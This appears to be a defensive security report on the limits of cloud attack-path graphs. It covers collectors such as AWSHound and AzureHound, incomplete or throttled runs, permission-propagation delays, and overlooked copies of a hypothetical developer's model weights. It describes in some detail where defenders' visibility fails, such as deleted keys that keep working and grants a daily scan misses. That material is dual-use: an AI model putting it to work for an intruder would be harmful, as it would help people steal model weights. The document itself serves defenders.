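AWSHound does cover some ways into the cluster from AWS. For example, it has edges for principals who can give themselves access to a cluster or link a service account to another role. But these edges depend on AWS permissions, so they don't cover a researcher whose access comes entirely from Kubernetes roles.

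AzureHound has the same limitation. It requests a list of Azure's managed clusters, and BloodHound has a node for them, but none of the 34 endpoints in SpecterOps' inventory belongs to a cluster.

Defenders can close much of this gap. Cartography can read Kubernetes as well as AWS, and an administrator can list who has permission to start programs in a namespace. Quillfen could put "trainer" in a namespace of its own and let only its job-scheduling system start programs there. The cluster's audit log, if enabled, would show attempts by anyone else.

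### Permissions on shared files

Training jobs often read from a shared file system because many machines need the same files. The permissions that determine who can read the data may then be on the files themselves.

In some Azure storage accounts, each file and directory can have an access control list. A person can be on one of these lists without having any role that covers blobs. AzureHound's inventory has no call that reads the lists, so even a graph with storage nodes and complete role definitions would omit access granted through them.

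On a typical Linux file system, each user has a number, and each file records an owner, a group and what others may do. A program can read a weight file if two things are true:

can read = (the machine can connect to the file system) and (the file's permissions allow the program's user number)

AWSHound can't show who can read data on shared file systems, because none of its nine modules covers them and it doesn't model the network rules that determine which machines can connect. Access Analyzer reads the policies on AWS's EFS file systems but not the permissions on each file.

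File permissions may also protect less than they seem to. If all of Quillfen's training programs run under the same user ID, they can all read the same files. An EFS administrator can address this by creating an access point, a separate entrance to the file system that assigns a fixed user ID and starting directory to anyone who connects through it. Giving each team its own access point would keep ordinary experiments from accessing the finished weights, provided the file system's policy required each team to use its own.

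### Why collectors stay out of the data plane

SpecterOps has good reason to keep its collectors away from stored data. If Quillfen's collector could read every bucket, anyone who stole its credentials could read the weights. AzureHound reads a key vault's metadata but can't open the secrets inside. AWSHound lists stored parameters without requesting their values, and it doesn't collect Lambda functions' code or the contents of their environment variables. SpecterOps acknowledges that an intruder who took over AzureHound would learn about attack paths, but the tool's read-only permissions wouldn't directly let them carry one out.

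AWSHound doesn't treat reading a secret as gaining a new identity, so it can miss access gained through stored credentials. If one of Quillfen's stored parameters held an access key for the weights account, AWSHound could show who was able to read the parameter, but its path searches would stop there and wouldn't show that those people could then enter the weights account.

But the argument doesn't justify most of the other gaps. Azure role definitions, Lake Formation permissions and Kubernetes roles describe who has access, and a collector can read them without reading any data. A Kubernetes administrator can let the collector list roles and service accounts but not secrets. Showing storage accounts in BloodHound would need even less, because AzureHound already requests them.

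Blob tags and file permissions are stored with the data, so collecting them involves a tradeoff. Quillfen could have a storage administrator regularly export the tags and permissions and give the collector only that list. This would be less convenient than a direct connection, but the collector would never need access to the weight files.

A collector that avoids the data plane isn't necessarily harmless, either. For AzureHound, SpecterOps used to recommend Azure's Reader role, which has broad access to configuration but isn't among NetSPI's 22 roles. "Reader and Data Access" is one of the 22, and an administrator who picked it by mistake would let the collector obtain the keys to every storage account in its scope. BloodHound wouldn't show the mistake, because it has no storage node for an edge to reach.

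## Can a collector tell that its run was incomplete?

A collector with too little access can be as hard to notice as one with too much, because only some missing permissions cause an error, and others leave a graph that looks complete. A default setting, a cap on the number of items or a provider's limit on requests can also cut a run short. If a search finds no path to Quillfen's weights, the team still has to check whether the collector covered everything it needed to.

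### Subscriptions that never appear

AzureHound first lists a customer's Azure subscriptions, then requests the virtual machines, key vaults and other resources in each one. The list contains only subscriptions that AzureHound's identity can read. If an administrator assigned its role on only one subscription, the list has one entry. AzureHound never requests anything from the others, so Azure refuses nothing and the log records no error.

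Suppose an engineer at Quillfen tried AzureHound with a role on only the subscription for internal tools and never widened the role's scope. Every later run would finish normally, and every graph would lack the subscription that holds the second copy of the weights. SpecterOps recommends assigning the role at the tenant root management group, the top of the hierarchy, because everything below inherits it, including subscriptions created later. An administrator who assigned the role one subscription at a time would have to remember to do so for each new one.

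Missing permissions in Microsoft Graph are often easier to detect. If AzureHound has no permission to read groups, Graph refuses the request and AzureHound logs that it can't continue processing groups. A log without errors is therefore reasonable evidence that AzureHound could call every Graph endpoint it needed, but it's no evidence that AzureHound listed every subscription.

### Users with missing details

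Graph can also accept a request but omit some of the requested data. The permissions User.ReadBasic.All and User.Read.All both let a collector list users, but SpecterOps found that the results differ when AzureHound requests more than the basic properties. To see when each user last signed in, the collector also needs AuditLog.Read.All. Graph returns status code 200 (success) whether or not it includes those properties.

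A user with a missing property still appears in the graph, but a path through that user can be harder to judge. For example, AzureHound collects whether each account is enabled, and without that property an analyst couldn't distinguish a path through a disabled account from a usable one. According to SpecterOps, BloodHound has displayed empty properties since October 2026. This makes a gap easier to spot, but an empty field could still mean either that the user has no value for that property or that the collector lacked permission to read it.

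### SpecterOps' comparison of two runs

SpecterOps had to deal with omitted properties when it reduced AzureHound's recommended permissions in June 2026. Its earlier guidance called for broad read access, which some customers' security policies didn't allow, so it needed to know whether a narrower set of permissions would return the same data.

Its first test was a permission matrix. The researcher created one identity for each candidate Graph permission, used each to call every Graph endpoint that AzureHound needs, and recorded whether Graph accepted the request. The matrix revealed some working combinations that Microsoft doesn't document. But it tested only access to each endpoint, not whether an accepted request returned every property.

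For the second test, the researcher created two identities in one test tenant (an organization's own Entra ID directory), one with the old, broad permissions and one with the narrow set. The researcher ran a full collection with each and compared the records, the logs and the object counts. Some records came back in a different order because AzureHound sends requests in parallel, but their contents were the same. The researcher also altered one output to confirm that the comparison would detect a real difference. Over several repetitions, every clean pair of consecutive runs matched on all three.

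This is good evidence that the narrow permissions can replace the broad ones in the version SpecterOps tested, but it doesn't show that either run was complete. Both identities used the same program, so a programming mistake would have affected both outputs equally. AzureHound had one such mistake until version 2.12.0. According to the changelog reproduced in NewReleases' *New features will require BH v9.0.0*, a function that lists the User Access Administrators of resource groups was filtering for the wrong role. Two runs of the older version could have matched while both omitted those administrators.

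Version 2.12.0 also began collecting Contributor assignments on management groups, resource groups and subscriptions. Contributors can get the keys to storage accounts, so a graph from an earlier version could have lacked some of the most important routes to Quillfen's Azure copy.

The outputs would also have matched for any resource type absent from the test tenant, because both runs would have returned nothing for it. Future versions of AzureHound may need permissions that the narrow set lacks, so SpecterOps advises customers to review their custom permissions at each upgrade.

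### Accounts that the collector can't enter

A run in AWS can miss whole accounts. AWSHound logs each account it can't enter. The gap should also be visible in the graph because, according to SpecterOps, the Organizations module collects the list of active accounts separately from their contents. A skipped account would appear with no users or roles, and an analyst can search for such accounts.

Cartography's documented setup for multiple accounts gives less warning. If an engineer forgets to add a new account to the configuration file, Cartography doesn't try to access that account, so it logs no error.

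If a role in another account trusts the forgotten account, Cartography labels the forgotten account "foreign", as it does an outsider's account. Quillfen's forgotten training account and its vendor's account could both have that label. To tell them apart, the team needs to compare the foreign accounts with the organization's list of members.

When a collector skips an account, it can miss edges from that account into others as well as edges within it. If AWSHound couldn't enter the training account, it would collect only the bucket's half of the grant to the training role, so it would omit the edge from that role to the bucket.

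For the vendor's role, Quillfen can never see the other half, but the graph can still record the relationship. SpecterOps shows a trust relationship with an outside vendor as an edge in BloodHound's AWS graph, and warns about "confused deputy" relationships, in which an outsider gets a trusted vendor to use its access on their behalf. An edge to the vendor shows Quillfen where to investigate, but not how many people can use that access.

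### People who sign in from elsewhere

Many companies let staff sign in to AWS through an outside identity provider such as Okta. AWS stores the roles, while Okta stores the groups that determine who can use them. AWSHound collects details of the identity providers registered in AWS, so it can show that a role trusts a provider, but not which employees belong to the Okta group that can use the role.

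Cartography can link an AWS role to the Okta group whose members may assume it if the company has connected Okta to AWS through SAML, a standard for passing sign-in information between systems. The team has to collect data from both Okta and AWS.

IAM Identity Center causes a similar gap within AWS. It creates roles in each account from permission sets, which are reusable bundles of permissions. AWSHound can collect those roles, but not the permission sets or the assignments that link people to those sets.

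Suppose every researcher at Quillfen signs in through Identity Center. AWSHound could show that a research role can read the weights bucket, but it would have no node for the researchers. An analyst who wanted to know what an intruder could reach from one researcher's account would have no node to start from. The analyst could instead look up the researcher's assignments in Identity Center and start from the resulting roles.

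### How much a single credential can miss

The worst case is a collector whose read permissions cover only part of the identity data. In *SkyEye*, Nguyen, Ho and To (2025) compared their own tool with five others across 22 scenarios using restricted AWS credentials. They scored each tool in each scenario by the weighted share of the expected identity information it recovered.

| Who could read the identity data | Scores of the five other tools |
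|---|---|
| One user, with permission to make the call that returns all of it | 1.00 for two tools, 0 for three |
| Four users, each with permission to read a part | 0 to 0.0425 |
| Four users, one of whom could make the full call | 0.25 for two tools, 0 for three |
| Four users, with the full call available only through a chain of roles | 0 for all five |

If one of these tools couldn't combine the users' credentials, Nguyen and colleagues ran it separately with each user's. Their own tool could combine them and scored 1.00 in all four scenarios. They also designed the scenarios, so the scores don't show how often companies divide read permissions this way. The credentials don't fully explain the low scores, since three tools recovered nothing even in the first scenario.

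The benchmark is still useful to defenders as a warning that a collector can authenticate successfully and see almost none of an account's identity data. A company can avoid this more easily than an outsider because it can give the collector permission to make the full call in every account. AWS's ready-made policies may need additions for other services. According to Cartography, the SecurityAudit policy lacks permissions for Inspector, AWS's vulnerability scanner, so an administrator who wants that data has to attach a second policy.

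### Data that the default settings leave out

A run can also be incomplete because nobody selected the missing data. A default AWSHound run, for example, leaves out buckets. An analyst who searches for Quillfen's weights bucket by name will see that it is missing, but a broader search, such as one for every outsider who can read a bucket, will return an empty result that looks reassuring.

SpecterOps hard-coded a cap of 1,000 files per bucket, which applies even when the S3 module is on. If Quillfen split each saved version of its model into 200 files, six versions would take up 1,200 files, and at least 200 would have no node. A search for one particular weight file could therefore fail. The edges to the bucket would still be present, because they depend on policies, so an analyst should search for paths to the bucket instead.

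By default, Cartography collects every AWS resource type it supports, but a team can restrict a run to save time and requests. One example in its configuration guide selects only virtual machines, buckets and identity data. Such a run would collect enough to find some routes to Quillfen's bucket, but nothing new about the encryption keys. Someone who opened the graph later would need to know which options the team had used.

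### Limits on requests

Cloud providers throttle API requests, meaning they refuse or delay those that exceed a quota. Quotas differ by service and by type of request. The figures below come from AWS's *Request quotas* for the Key Management Service, Microsoft's *Understand how Azure Resource Manager throttles requests*, and Microsoft's published limits for Graph.

| Request | Documented quota | Where the quota applies |
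|---|---|---|
| Read an AWS key policy | 1,000 per second | Each account and region |
| List the grants on an AWS key | 100 per second | Each account and region |
| Find when an AWS key was last used | 5 per second | Each account and region |
| Read through Azure Resource Manager | 250 at once, refilled at 25 per second | Each identity in each subscription |
| List Azure storage accounts | 100 per five minutes | Each subscription and region |
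| Read identity data through Graph | 8,000 units per 10 seconds, for more than 500 users | Each application in each tenant |
| Read sign-in activity through Graph | 10 per minute | Each application in each tenant |

The Azure Resource Manager figures apply to subscriptions that Microsoft has moved to a new system since 2024. The older limit was 12,000 reads per hour for each of Azure's many Resource Manager instances. In Graph, some requests use more of the quota than others. For example, listing a group's members normally uses three units.

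AWS counts requests from every principal in the account towards a key quota, including requests that its own services make on the customer's behalf. AWS might therefore throttle a collector because other programs are making many requests. Graph can also throttle an application that is below its published quota if the service is under heavy load.

#### One request per key

Encryption keys show how the quotas affect a large run, because a collector has to request the grants on each key separately. If the collector works through one account at a time at the full permitted rate, then:

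time = accounts × keys per account × requests per key ÷ requests per second

In the earlier example of 500 accounts with 20 keys each, all in one region, listing the grants takes 500 × 20 × 1 ÷ 100 = 100 seconds if each list fits in one response. Reading the key policies takes 10 seconds. Finding when each key was last used takes 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes.

The quota is therefore a poor reason to skip grants, although a team might skip the last-used dates because of it. Each account has its own quota, so a collector that assumed a role in several accounts at once could finish sooner. Keys with many grants would take longer. At 100 grants per response, a key with the maximum of 50,000 grants would need 500 requests, or five seconds at the full rate.

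Waiting for responses can slow a collector more than the quota does. If it sends one request at a time and each response takes a tenth of a second, the 10,000 requests for grants take about 17 minutes instead of 100 seconds.

#### Several requests per bucket

Buckets need more requests, probably about seven each, because AWSHound reads four kinds of access settings for each bucket and also collects the region, the tags and some of the files. If each of the 500 accounts had 50 buckets, the run would need 175,000 requests, which would take nearly five hours at ten responses per second.

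SpecterOps reports about 15 minutes of processing for an organization of similar size. A team that wanted a new graph every morning could reasonably decide that buckets weren't worth the wait. AWSHound's S3 filter wouldn't help, because it reduces the data the tool processes, not the number of live requests. Sending 20 requests at a time would cut the wait to about 15 minutes but make throttling more likely.

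For Quillfen, limiting the accounts makes more sense than skipping the buckets. AWSHound can collect from selected accounts, so the team could run the S3 module only on the weights and training accounts. The results would cover only principals in those two accounts, but they would be much better than a graph without the weights bucket.

#### Azure and Microsoft Graph

AzureHound requests the role assignments on individual resources as well as on subscriptions and resource groups. Under Azure's new system, an identity can make 250 read requests immediately and then 25 per second, so the minimum time for n requests in one subscription, where n is above 250, is:

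time in seconds = (n − 250) ÷ 25

For 2,000 resources, this comes to 70 seconds. A collector reading 300 such subscriptions one after another would take almost six hours. In principle, it could read them all in parallel in just over a minute, because each subscription has a separate allowance.

Storage has a tighter limit. AzureHound makes one request per storage account to list its containers, although BloodHound doesn't show this data. If Microsoft counts these requests towards the quota of 100 list operations per five minutes, listing the containers for a subscription with 250 storage accounts in one region would take at least 10 minutes.

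Sign-in activity is also slow to collect, because Graph returns only 100 users per response by default. At 10 requests per minute, a directory of 50,000 users takes 500 requests and 50 minutes. Microsoft recommends requesting 500 users at a time, which reduces this to 10 minutes. Practical 365's *Why Graph Throttling Doesn’t Seem to Affect Graph SDK Cmdlets* reports that scripts can make far more requests before throttling begins if they don't request sign-in activity. Skipping this data loses information about which users are active, but doesn't affect the group memberships and role assignments that create paths.

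### When retries run out

Throttling delays a run, but data is missing only if the collector gives up. Azure Resource Manager and Graph report throttling with status code 429 and usually specify how long to wait. If a collector retries too early, Resource Manager doesn't process the request and specifies a new wait. Graph continues to count requests while throttling an application, so Microsoft advises against immediate retries. A few Graph services, including the one for conditional access rules, don't specify a wait, so the collector has to choose its own.

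Cartography attempts most AWS requests up to three times, and Lambda requests twice. Its configuration guide explains how to raise the limit for most requests, but not what happens to the graph after the last attempt fails. SpecterOps' announcement of AWSHound describes what happens when the tool can't enter an account, but not when one request inside an account keeps failing. For AzureHound, SpecterOps gives an example of an error that stops the processing of groups, but a missing permission causes that error.

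Lists arrive in pages, so a collector that received two pages of roles and then failed to get the third could discard the list, keep the first two pages or stop the run. Keeping the two pages preserves useful data but leaves the graph with a partial list that looks complete. In AWSHound, a failed request for a key policy can also remove real edges to the key.

GitHound, a SpecterOps collector for GitHub, handles quotas more openly. SpecterOps says the tool monitors its remaining allowance and pauses when none is left. The documentation also estimates how many requests each step needs, so a team can work out beforehand how long a run should take. For example, reading an organization with C custom roles takes 3 + 2C requests.

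### Evidence that the collector looked

An empty result could mean that the collector found no access, or that a request failed or was never sent. Several kinds of records can help a team tell which happened.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Error log | Refused requests and accounts that AWSHound skipped | Azure subscriptions outside the role's scope |
| Cartography's sync metadata | Whether a particular kind of collection took place in an account | Resources missing from that collection |
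| AWS's account summary | A shortfall in users, groups or roles | Missing buckets, keys and grants |
| Object counts from successive runs | A sudden loss of data | A gap that was present in both runs |
| The organization's account list | Whole accounts missing from the graph | Gaps within an account |

Cartography's sync metadata comes closest to separating "no access found" from "not checked". After collecting an account's buckets, Cartography can add a node that records the account number and resource type. If the node exists but the graph has no buckets for that account, Cartography checked and found none. Without the node, the team has no evidence that Cartography checked. The documented fields don't include a count or an error status, so the node can't show whether the collection was complete.

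For identity data, a team can also check the count. AWS's account summary gives the number of users, groups and roles in an account, and Cartography stores these totals on the account's node. If the summary gives 412 roles and the graph contains 380, 32 are missing. For Azure, an administrator with access to the whole tenant could supply a list of subscriptions to compare with the graph.

Totals can mislead when a new version changes how a tool identifies objects. SpecterOps has warned that older versions of AzureHound may create duplicate nodes after a planned change to BloodHound Enterprise. If a run added 50 duplicates and missed 50 real users, the total would stay the same. Comparing individual objects' identifiers would avoid this problem.

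A team also needs to check that the data reached the graph. BloodHound rejected uploads from some packaged versions of AzureHound because of an invalid version number, which SpecterOps (2026) has since fixed. In September 2026 SpecterOps introduced alerts for collectors that go offline, but withdrew them nine days later to improve them. Such alerts could show that a collector had stopped, but not that it was running with too little access.

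SpecterOps' Okta collector had a fault in which it appeared to connect successfully but returned incomplete data. BloodHound's ready-made searches for Okta then found nothing. A team that had seen results from those searches before would have had reason to investigate, but a team new to the collector could easily have concluded that its Okta configuration was safe.

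## How far does a graph lag behind changing permissions?

Even a complete run describes the past. By the time an analyst searches for a path to Quillfen's weights, an administrator may have changed a policy, and the provider may not yet be applying the change. Three delays contribute to the gap:

- The enforcement delay lasts from a change until the provider applies it to requests.
- The read delay lasts from a change until the provider's read calls return it.
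- The snapshot's age is the time between the collector's read and someone's use of the graph.

### From a change to its enforcement

IAM is eventually consistent, which means that parts of the system may temporarily differ after a change. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* warns that changes "take time to become visible from all possible endpoints". Some of the delay comes from sending data between servers, replication zones and regions, and some from caches that keep an old answer until it expires. The warning also covers tags that policies use to decide access.

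AWS stores the roles and policies for all its commercial regions in one control plane in Virginia. It copies them to each region, where a separate replica authorizes requests. Just after a change, AWS might therefore allow a request in one region and refuse the same request in another.

AWS's *How to monitor and query IAM resources at scale* puts the delay at several seconds or longer. Leon, in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, says Eduard Agavriloae of the security company OFFENSAI found that deleted AWS access keys keep working for about four seconds. Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence*, an analysis of OFFENSAI's research, gives "a few seconds" for IAM changes in general. Changes to encryption keys can take longer. AWS's *Amazon KMS eventual consistency* says the delay is typically less than a few seconds but can be several minutes in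 some cases, and Grzelak quotes a similar warning from AWS about grants.

Microsoft's *Troubleshoot Azure RBAC* and Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* document longer delays, especially for access through groups.

| Change | Time until the provider enforces it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AWS role or policy | Several seconds or longer | AWS |
| Azure role assignment | Up to 10 minutes | Microsoft |
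| Built-in Azure role on a management group, for access to data | Possibly several hours | Microsoft |
| Group or role membership of an Azure managed identity | Possibly several hours | Microsoft |
| Google Cloud policy | Typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or longer | Google Cloud |
| Google group membership | Typically several minutes, potentially hours or longer | Google Cloud |
| Deleted Google API key | About 8 to 23 minutes in ten trials | Leon |
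| Deleted Gemini API key in the newer format | About 1 minute | Leon |
| Deleted Google service account key | About 5 seconds | Leon |

According to Google Cloud, removing someone from a group generally takes longer to spread than adding them. Slow removal is worse for a defender than slow addition, because access continues after an administrator has tried to end it.

Leon's May 2026 test for Aikido, a security company, shows how unevenly a deletion can spread. In each of ten trials over two days, Leon created a Google API key, deleted it and then used it to send three to five requests per second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The median time from deletion to the last successful request was about 16 minutes. One minute after deletion, Google accepted 79% of the requests in one trial and 5% in another.

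The success rate also varied by location. In five more trials that Leon ran from virtual machines in the US, Europe and Asia, the median over the whole window was 22% from Asia and about 49% from both the US and Europe.

The longest window Leon observed was 23 minutes, but a higher rate of requests might have revealed a longer one. The much shorter windows for other Google credentials suggest that Google could revoke API keys faster. Google closed Leon's report without a fix because, as Leon understands it, the company considers the delay a known property of the system. Leon advises defenders to allow 30 minutes for a deletion to take effect and to monitor the key's usage during that time.

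### What read calls return meanwhile

According to AWS's guidance on monitoring, IAM's read calls return a change immediately after someone makes it, but AWS takes longer to enforce it. A collector can therefore see a policy that AWS isn't yet applying. AWS's general warning doesn't distinguish between reading a change back and enforcing it.

After an administrator removes an Azure role assignment, a PowerShell command that lists one principal's assignments may still include it for about 10 minutes, because PowerShell caches the list. Microsoft recommends listing every assignment in the subscription and filtering the result instead.

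The type of error depends on whether the read calls or the enforcement catches up first.

| Change | Read calls catch up first | Enforcement catches up first |
|---|---|---|
| Someone adds a grant | False edge | Missing edge |
| Someone removes a grant | Missing edge | False edge |

Deleted Google API keys fall into the bottom left cell. Google immediately removes the key from its console and tells the user that it no longer works, but may accept it for many more minutes. The usage graph doesn't fully solve this, because it groups rejected requests from all deleted keys under one "unknown" label. A defender has to look for successful requests with the leaked key.

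### A run that mixes moments

A large run can take hours, partly because of throttling, so its records come from different times. AWS advises customers to read accounts one at a time to avoid throttling, which spreads the reads over an even longer period. It also suggests fetching its ready-made policies once and reusing the copy for about 24 hours. A graph built this way could combine a role from this morning with yesterday's version of the policy attached to it.

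If one change occurs during a run, the collector gets either the old document or the new one, so the graph matches the configuration before or after the change. If two changes occur, the graph can include the later one and miss the earlier one, showing a combination of permissions that never existed.

Suppose a collector reads the trust policy of a role in Quillfen's weights account at 09:00 and the bucket policy at 09:15. A contractor has a user in the same account and permission to assume roles there. If we ignore the encryption key, two changes made between those reads could cause the graph to show a false path or miss a real one.

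| Time | False path | Hidden path |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00, collector reads the trust policy | It names the contractor | It doesn't name the contractor |
| 09:05 | An administrator removes the contractor from the trust policy | An administrator adds the contractor to the trust policy |
| 09:10 | The administrator adds the role to the bucket policy | The administrator removes the contractor's own entry from the bucket policy |
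| 09:15, collector reads the bucket policy | It names the role | It names the role but not the contractor |
| Path in the graph | Contractor to role to bucket | None from the contractor |
| Real access | The contractor could never assume the role while it had access to the bucket | The contractor had access throughout |

Both sequences are ordinary administrative work. In the false path, the administrator sensibly removes the contractor before giving the role access to the weights. In the hidden path, the administrator replaces a direct grant with access through a role.

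Administrators often change related policies together, so assuming that the changes are independent underestimates the risk. If each policy changed independently once a month, the chance of both changing in a given 15-minute period would be less than one in eight million. The risk is highest during a reorganization of access, when a team is also likely to run a collector to check its work.

The collector can catch the problem by reading the trust policy again. If it gets the same document at 09:16, both policies were in force at 09:15, unless someone changed the trust policy and changed it back. Rereading every policy would repeat much of the run, but a team could reread only those on paths to the weights. CloudTrail can also show whether anyone changed those policies during the run.

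AWS Config records the configuration of resources in accounts where the customer has enabled it, and can return their current or past state. An analyst could use it to compare both policies as they were at the same moment. It doesn't return the text of AWS's ready-made policies, so the analyst would need to get that separately.

### Sessions that outlast a permission

Calling the path false also presumes that the contractor hadn't already assumed the role. If they had assumed it at 09:04, removing them from the trust policy at 09:05 would have blocked new sessions but not ended the open one. That session would have gained access to the bucket when the role did at 09:10.

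As with copied storage keys, the current list of permitted principals doesn't show everyone who may have access. If a role allows sessions of a certain maximum length, anyone who could assume it within the past period of that length may still be using it, and so may anyone they gave the session's credentials to. CloudTrail's records of role assumptions can help identify them, and shorter sessions reduce the problem.

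An administrator can restrict an open session by changing the role's permissions, because AWS checks them on each request. AWS's feature for revoking sessions does this by adding a deny policy to the role. Sonrai Security points out that a session policy can't restrict a session that is already open, because AWS applies one only when a session begins.

An intruder with broad IAM permissions might be able to reverse changes to a role or user before AWS enforces them. Sonrai tested nearly a dozen ways of containing such an intruder and recommends a service control policy that denies everything to the compromised principal. The advantage of this policy is that even an administrator in a member account can't detach it, not that it takes effect faster. OFFENSAI describes a quarantine policy that only a designated incident response role can remove.

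Sonrai sells a product that relies on service control policies, but AWS's design explains why they work here. Standalone accounts can't use them, and they don't cover the management account.

BloodHound already accounts for some session data becoming outdated faster than the rest of a graph. Its HasSession edges record where users are signed in on Windows computers, and since April 2026 administrators have been able to delete those edges without clearing anything else.

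### Roles activated on request

Some companies reduce standing access by making people eligible for a role instead of giving it permanently. In Azure and Entra ID, Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management (PIM) lets an eligible person activate the role when they need it. An administrator can require multi-factor authentication, a written reason or someone else's approval before activation.

Since version 7.6.0, BloodHound has recorded which users and groups are eligible for Entra ID roles, what activation requires, and who can approve a request. SpecterOps' *AZRoleEligible* defines an edge from an eligible user or group to the role, and a principal whose role is active also gets an ordinary role edge.

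Azure resource roles, which control access to subscriptions, storage accounts and other infrastructure, can be eligible too. Microsoft's troubleshooting guide, for example, mentions people eligible to become Owner of a subscription. But AzureHound doesn't appear to collect these eligible assignments. SpecterOps' *AzureHound Data Collection and Permissions* lists eligible assignments under Entra ID but only "RBAC role assignments" under Azure Resource Manager. The June 2026 inventory of API calls also omits them for Azure resources, and SpecterOps announced no change in its releases up to November 16.

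The documentation for the Entra ID edge links to an API for reading them, so SpecterOps could close this gap with another request and another read permission.

For now, if an engineer is eligible to become Contributor on the resource group that holds Quillfen's Azure weights, the graph would probably show an edge from the engineer to that group only if AzureHound ran while the role was active. If the engineer activated the role for eight hours a week, a run at a random time would have about a 5% chance of catching it, and runs at three in the morning would probably always miss it.

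Moving people from permanent to eligible roles would therefore make Quillfen's graph look safer than it should. The change is a real improvement if activation requires approval. But if an engineer can activate the role without approval, someone who takes over their account may be able to do the same. Quillfen should separately export the list of eligible resource roles and their approval rules, and check both alongside the graph.

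### Access Analyzer's delays

Access Analyzer's external findings usually lag by up to 30 minutes, but some take longer. AWS says the delay can reach six hours for a multi-region access point, which gives buckets in several regions a shared endpoint.

A change to a resource control policy doesn't trigger a new scan, so the analyzer picks it up at the next periodic scan, within 24 hours. If Quillfen tightened such a policy, an old finding might stay active for up to a day, which would be confusing but harmless. If Quillfen loosened one, the vendor or another outsider could gain access up to a day before the finding reflected it. Problems with the delivery of CloudTrail logs can cause the same delay.

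Internal findings update more slowly. AWS warns that they can take several minutes or hours to reflect a change, and it described the analysis as daily when it introduced them. To check whether a fix has resolved an external finding, an administrator can request a new scan of the resource instead of waiting.

The initial scan of an account is a separate problem, because the analyzer doesn't indicate when it has finished. Grzelak turned on an analyzer in the test account and compared its results over time with the final total.

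| Minutes after creation | Share of eventual findings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 6 | 24% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 15 | 35% |
| 20 | 100% |

The analyzer's status changed to "active" within seconds of its creation, and Grzelak found no field in the API that distinguished a scan in progress from a finished one. Waiting for the number of findings to level off wouldn't have been reliable either, because it barely changed between minutes 6 and 10, when three-quarters of the findings were still missing. These results come from one account, so 20 minutes isn't a safe waiting time for others. A team with a new analyzer would do better to wait a day before relying on its results.

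### Standing paths and incidents

A delay of seconds or minutes hardly matters for a standing path, one that stays open for weeks. If an administrator accidentally gives a research role permanent access to Quillfen's weights, a later run can still find it. The interval between runs has more effect:

longest wait = interval between runs + length of a run + processing time

If a daily run takes five hours to collect data and 15 minutes to process it, a new grant could take about 29 hours to appear in the graph. A team that collected once a month could wait over four weeks. Eligible Azure roles may not appear even if the team runs AzureHound more often.

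Even a daily run can miss short-lived grants. Suppose Quillfen collects every night, and one afternoon an administrator opens the bucket to another team for two hours. No graph will show that access, although CloudTrail will record both policy changes. For changes that need a quick response, AWS recommends automated alerts based on CloudTrail, AWS Config or EventBridge, a service that passes events to other programs. Quillfen could use these alerts to reread the policies that control access to its weights whenever they change. AWS warns that a program may hit request limits if it makes a separate API call for every event, so it should queue or combine those calls.

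During an incident, minutes matter, and a new collector run is poor evidence that an intruder has lost access. Suppose the program that serves Quillfen's Azure weights uses a managed identity that gets its access through a group. If responders remove the identity from the group, the program may still be able to read the weights for several hours, even if a new AzureHound run shows that the membership is gone. Responders should also stop the program and check the storage account's access logs, if Quillfen has enabled them, for requests that still succeed.

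## Which gaps could hide a path to stored model weights?

A weight store is any place that holds a usable copy of a model's weights. One example is Quillfen's release bucket, which holds the finished weights, but a copy from anywhere else would be just as useful to an intruder. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), someone who obtains a model's weights could remove its safeguards and redistribute it. Developers make extra copies for ordinary reasons, such as to resume a training job after a failure.

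| Weight store | How the weights get there | Why a search for routes to the release bucket can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Release bucket | The developer saves the finished model | It is the target of the search |
| Training checkpoints | A training job saves its progress at intervals | They may be in another bucket with more readers |
| Shared file system | Many machines need the same files | Permissions on the files determine who can read them |
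| Disks of inference machines | A machine loads the model to answer users' requests | Anyone who controls the machine may be able to read its disk |
| Disk snapshots and machine images | Engineers or schedules copy the disks | Each copy has its own list of accounts |
| Replicas | A rule copies the bucket's files elsewhere | The destination has its own policy |
| Backups | A backup service copies buckets, disks or file systems | Someone with permission to restore a backup can create a new copy |
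| Model registries and container images | Engineers package the weights with the program that runs them | The registry has its own policies |
| Managed-service copies | The developer uploads the model to a service such as Bedrock | The service keeps its own sharing records |

A path search only finds routes to the destination that the analyst chooses. If R₁ is the set of people who can read the first weight store, R₂ the set for the second, and so on, then:

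everyone who can get the weights = R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ ... ∪ Rₙ

Suppose 8 people at Quillfen can read the release bucket and 40 can read the training checkpoints, with 5 in both groups. Even a perfect graph of routes to the release bucket would show only 8 people, although 43 could take a copy of the model.

A search can only find paths to destinations that are in the graph. SpecterOps's AWSHound records the identifiers of each virtual machine's disks and the image it started from, but its graph has no nodes for disks, images or snapshots. The graph does have edges for principals who can run commands on a machine, so an analyst who knows which machines have loaded the weights can search for paths to those machines instead.

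Grzelak notes that AWS can write an entire machine image into a bucket as a single object. If the bucket belongs to another account, the image leaves Quillfen's control even though no one added that account to the image's sharing list.

### RAND's analysis and later work

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which much of the later work builds on, lists 38 ways to steal weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts for it, including 14 senior staff at companies that develop the most advanced AI models. One of the ways is to take a copy that the security team doesn't know about or protects less carefully than the main one. RAND's examples include backups, researchers' own copies and checkpoints left over from training.

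RAND concludes that someone could steal model weights through an additional copy even if the developer's security were otherwise comprehensive. It found precedents involving other kinds of data. At Uber, for example, attackers exploited backups of user databases in an environment that was less secure than the production systems.

The report also describes five security levels, each designed to stop a more capable attacker than the last. At level 2, which should stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals, a developer keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops. The developer also either prevents unauthorized copies or regularly searches its network for them. At level 3, which should stop criminal groups and insiders, the weights stay in a few central locations and researchers can't make further copies.

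Level 3 also limits how many people have each kind of access:

- 100 people can run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts how much data comes out.
- 50 can work with the weights directly on an isolated network.
- 20 can copy the weights.

A developer can't tell whether it meets these limits without a complete list of who has access. If Quillfen relied on the search for routes to its release bucket, it would count 8 people and conclude that it was well under the limit of 20, when the true figure is 43.

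Some of RAND's experts thought that weights could not be secure unless the developer cut the number of people with access, for example to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or infeasible. RAND presents its levels as a guide, not a compliance standard. Quillfen would also miss level 3 because of its testing vendor, since RAND's version lets no third-party service access the weights.

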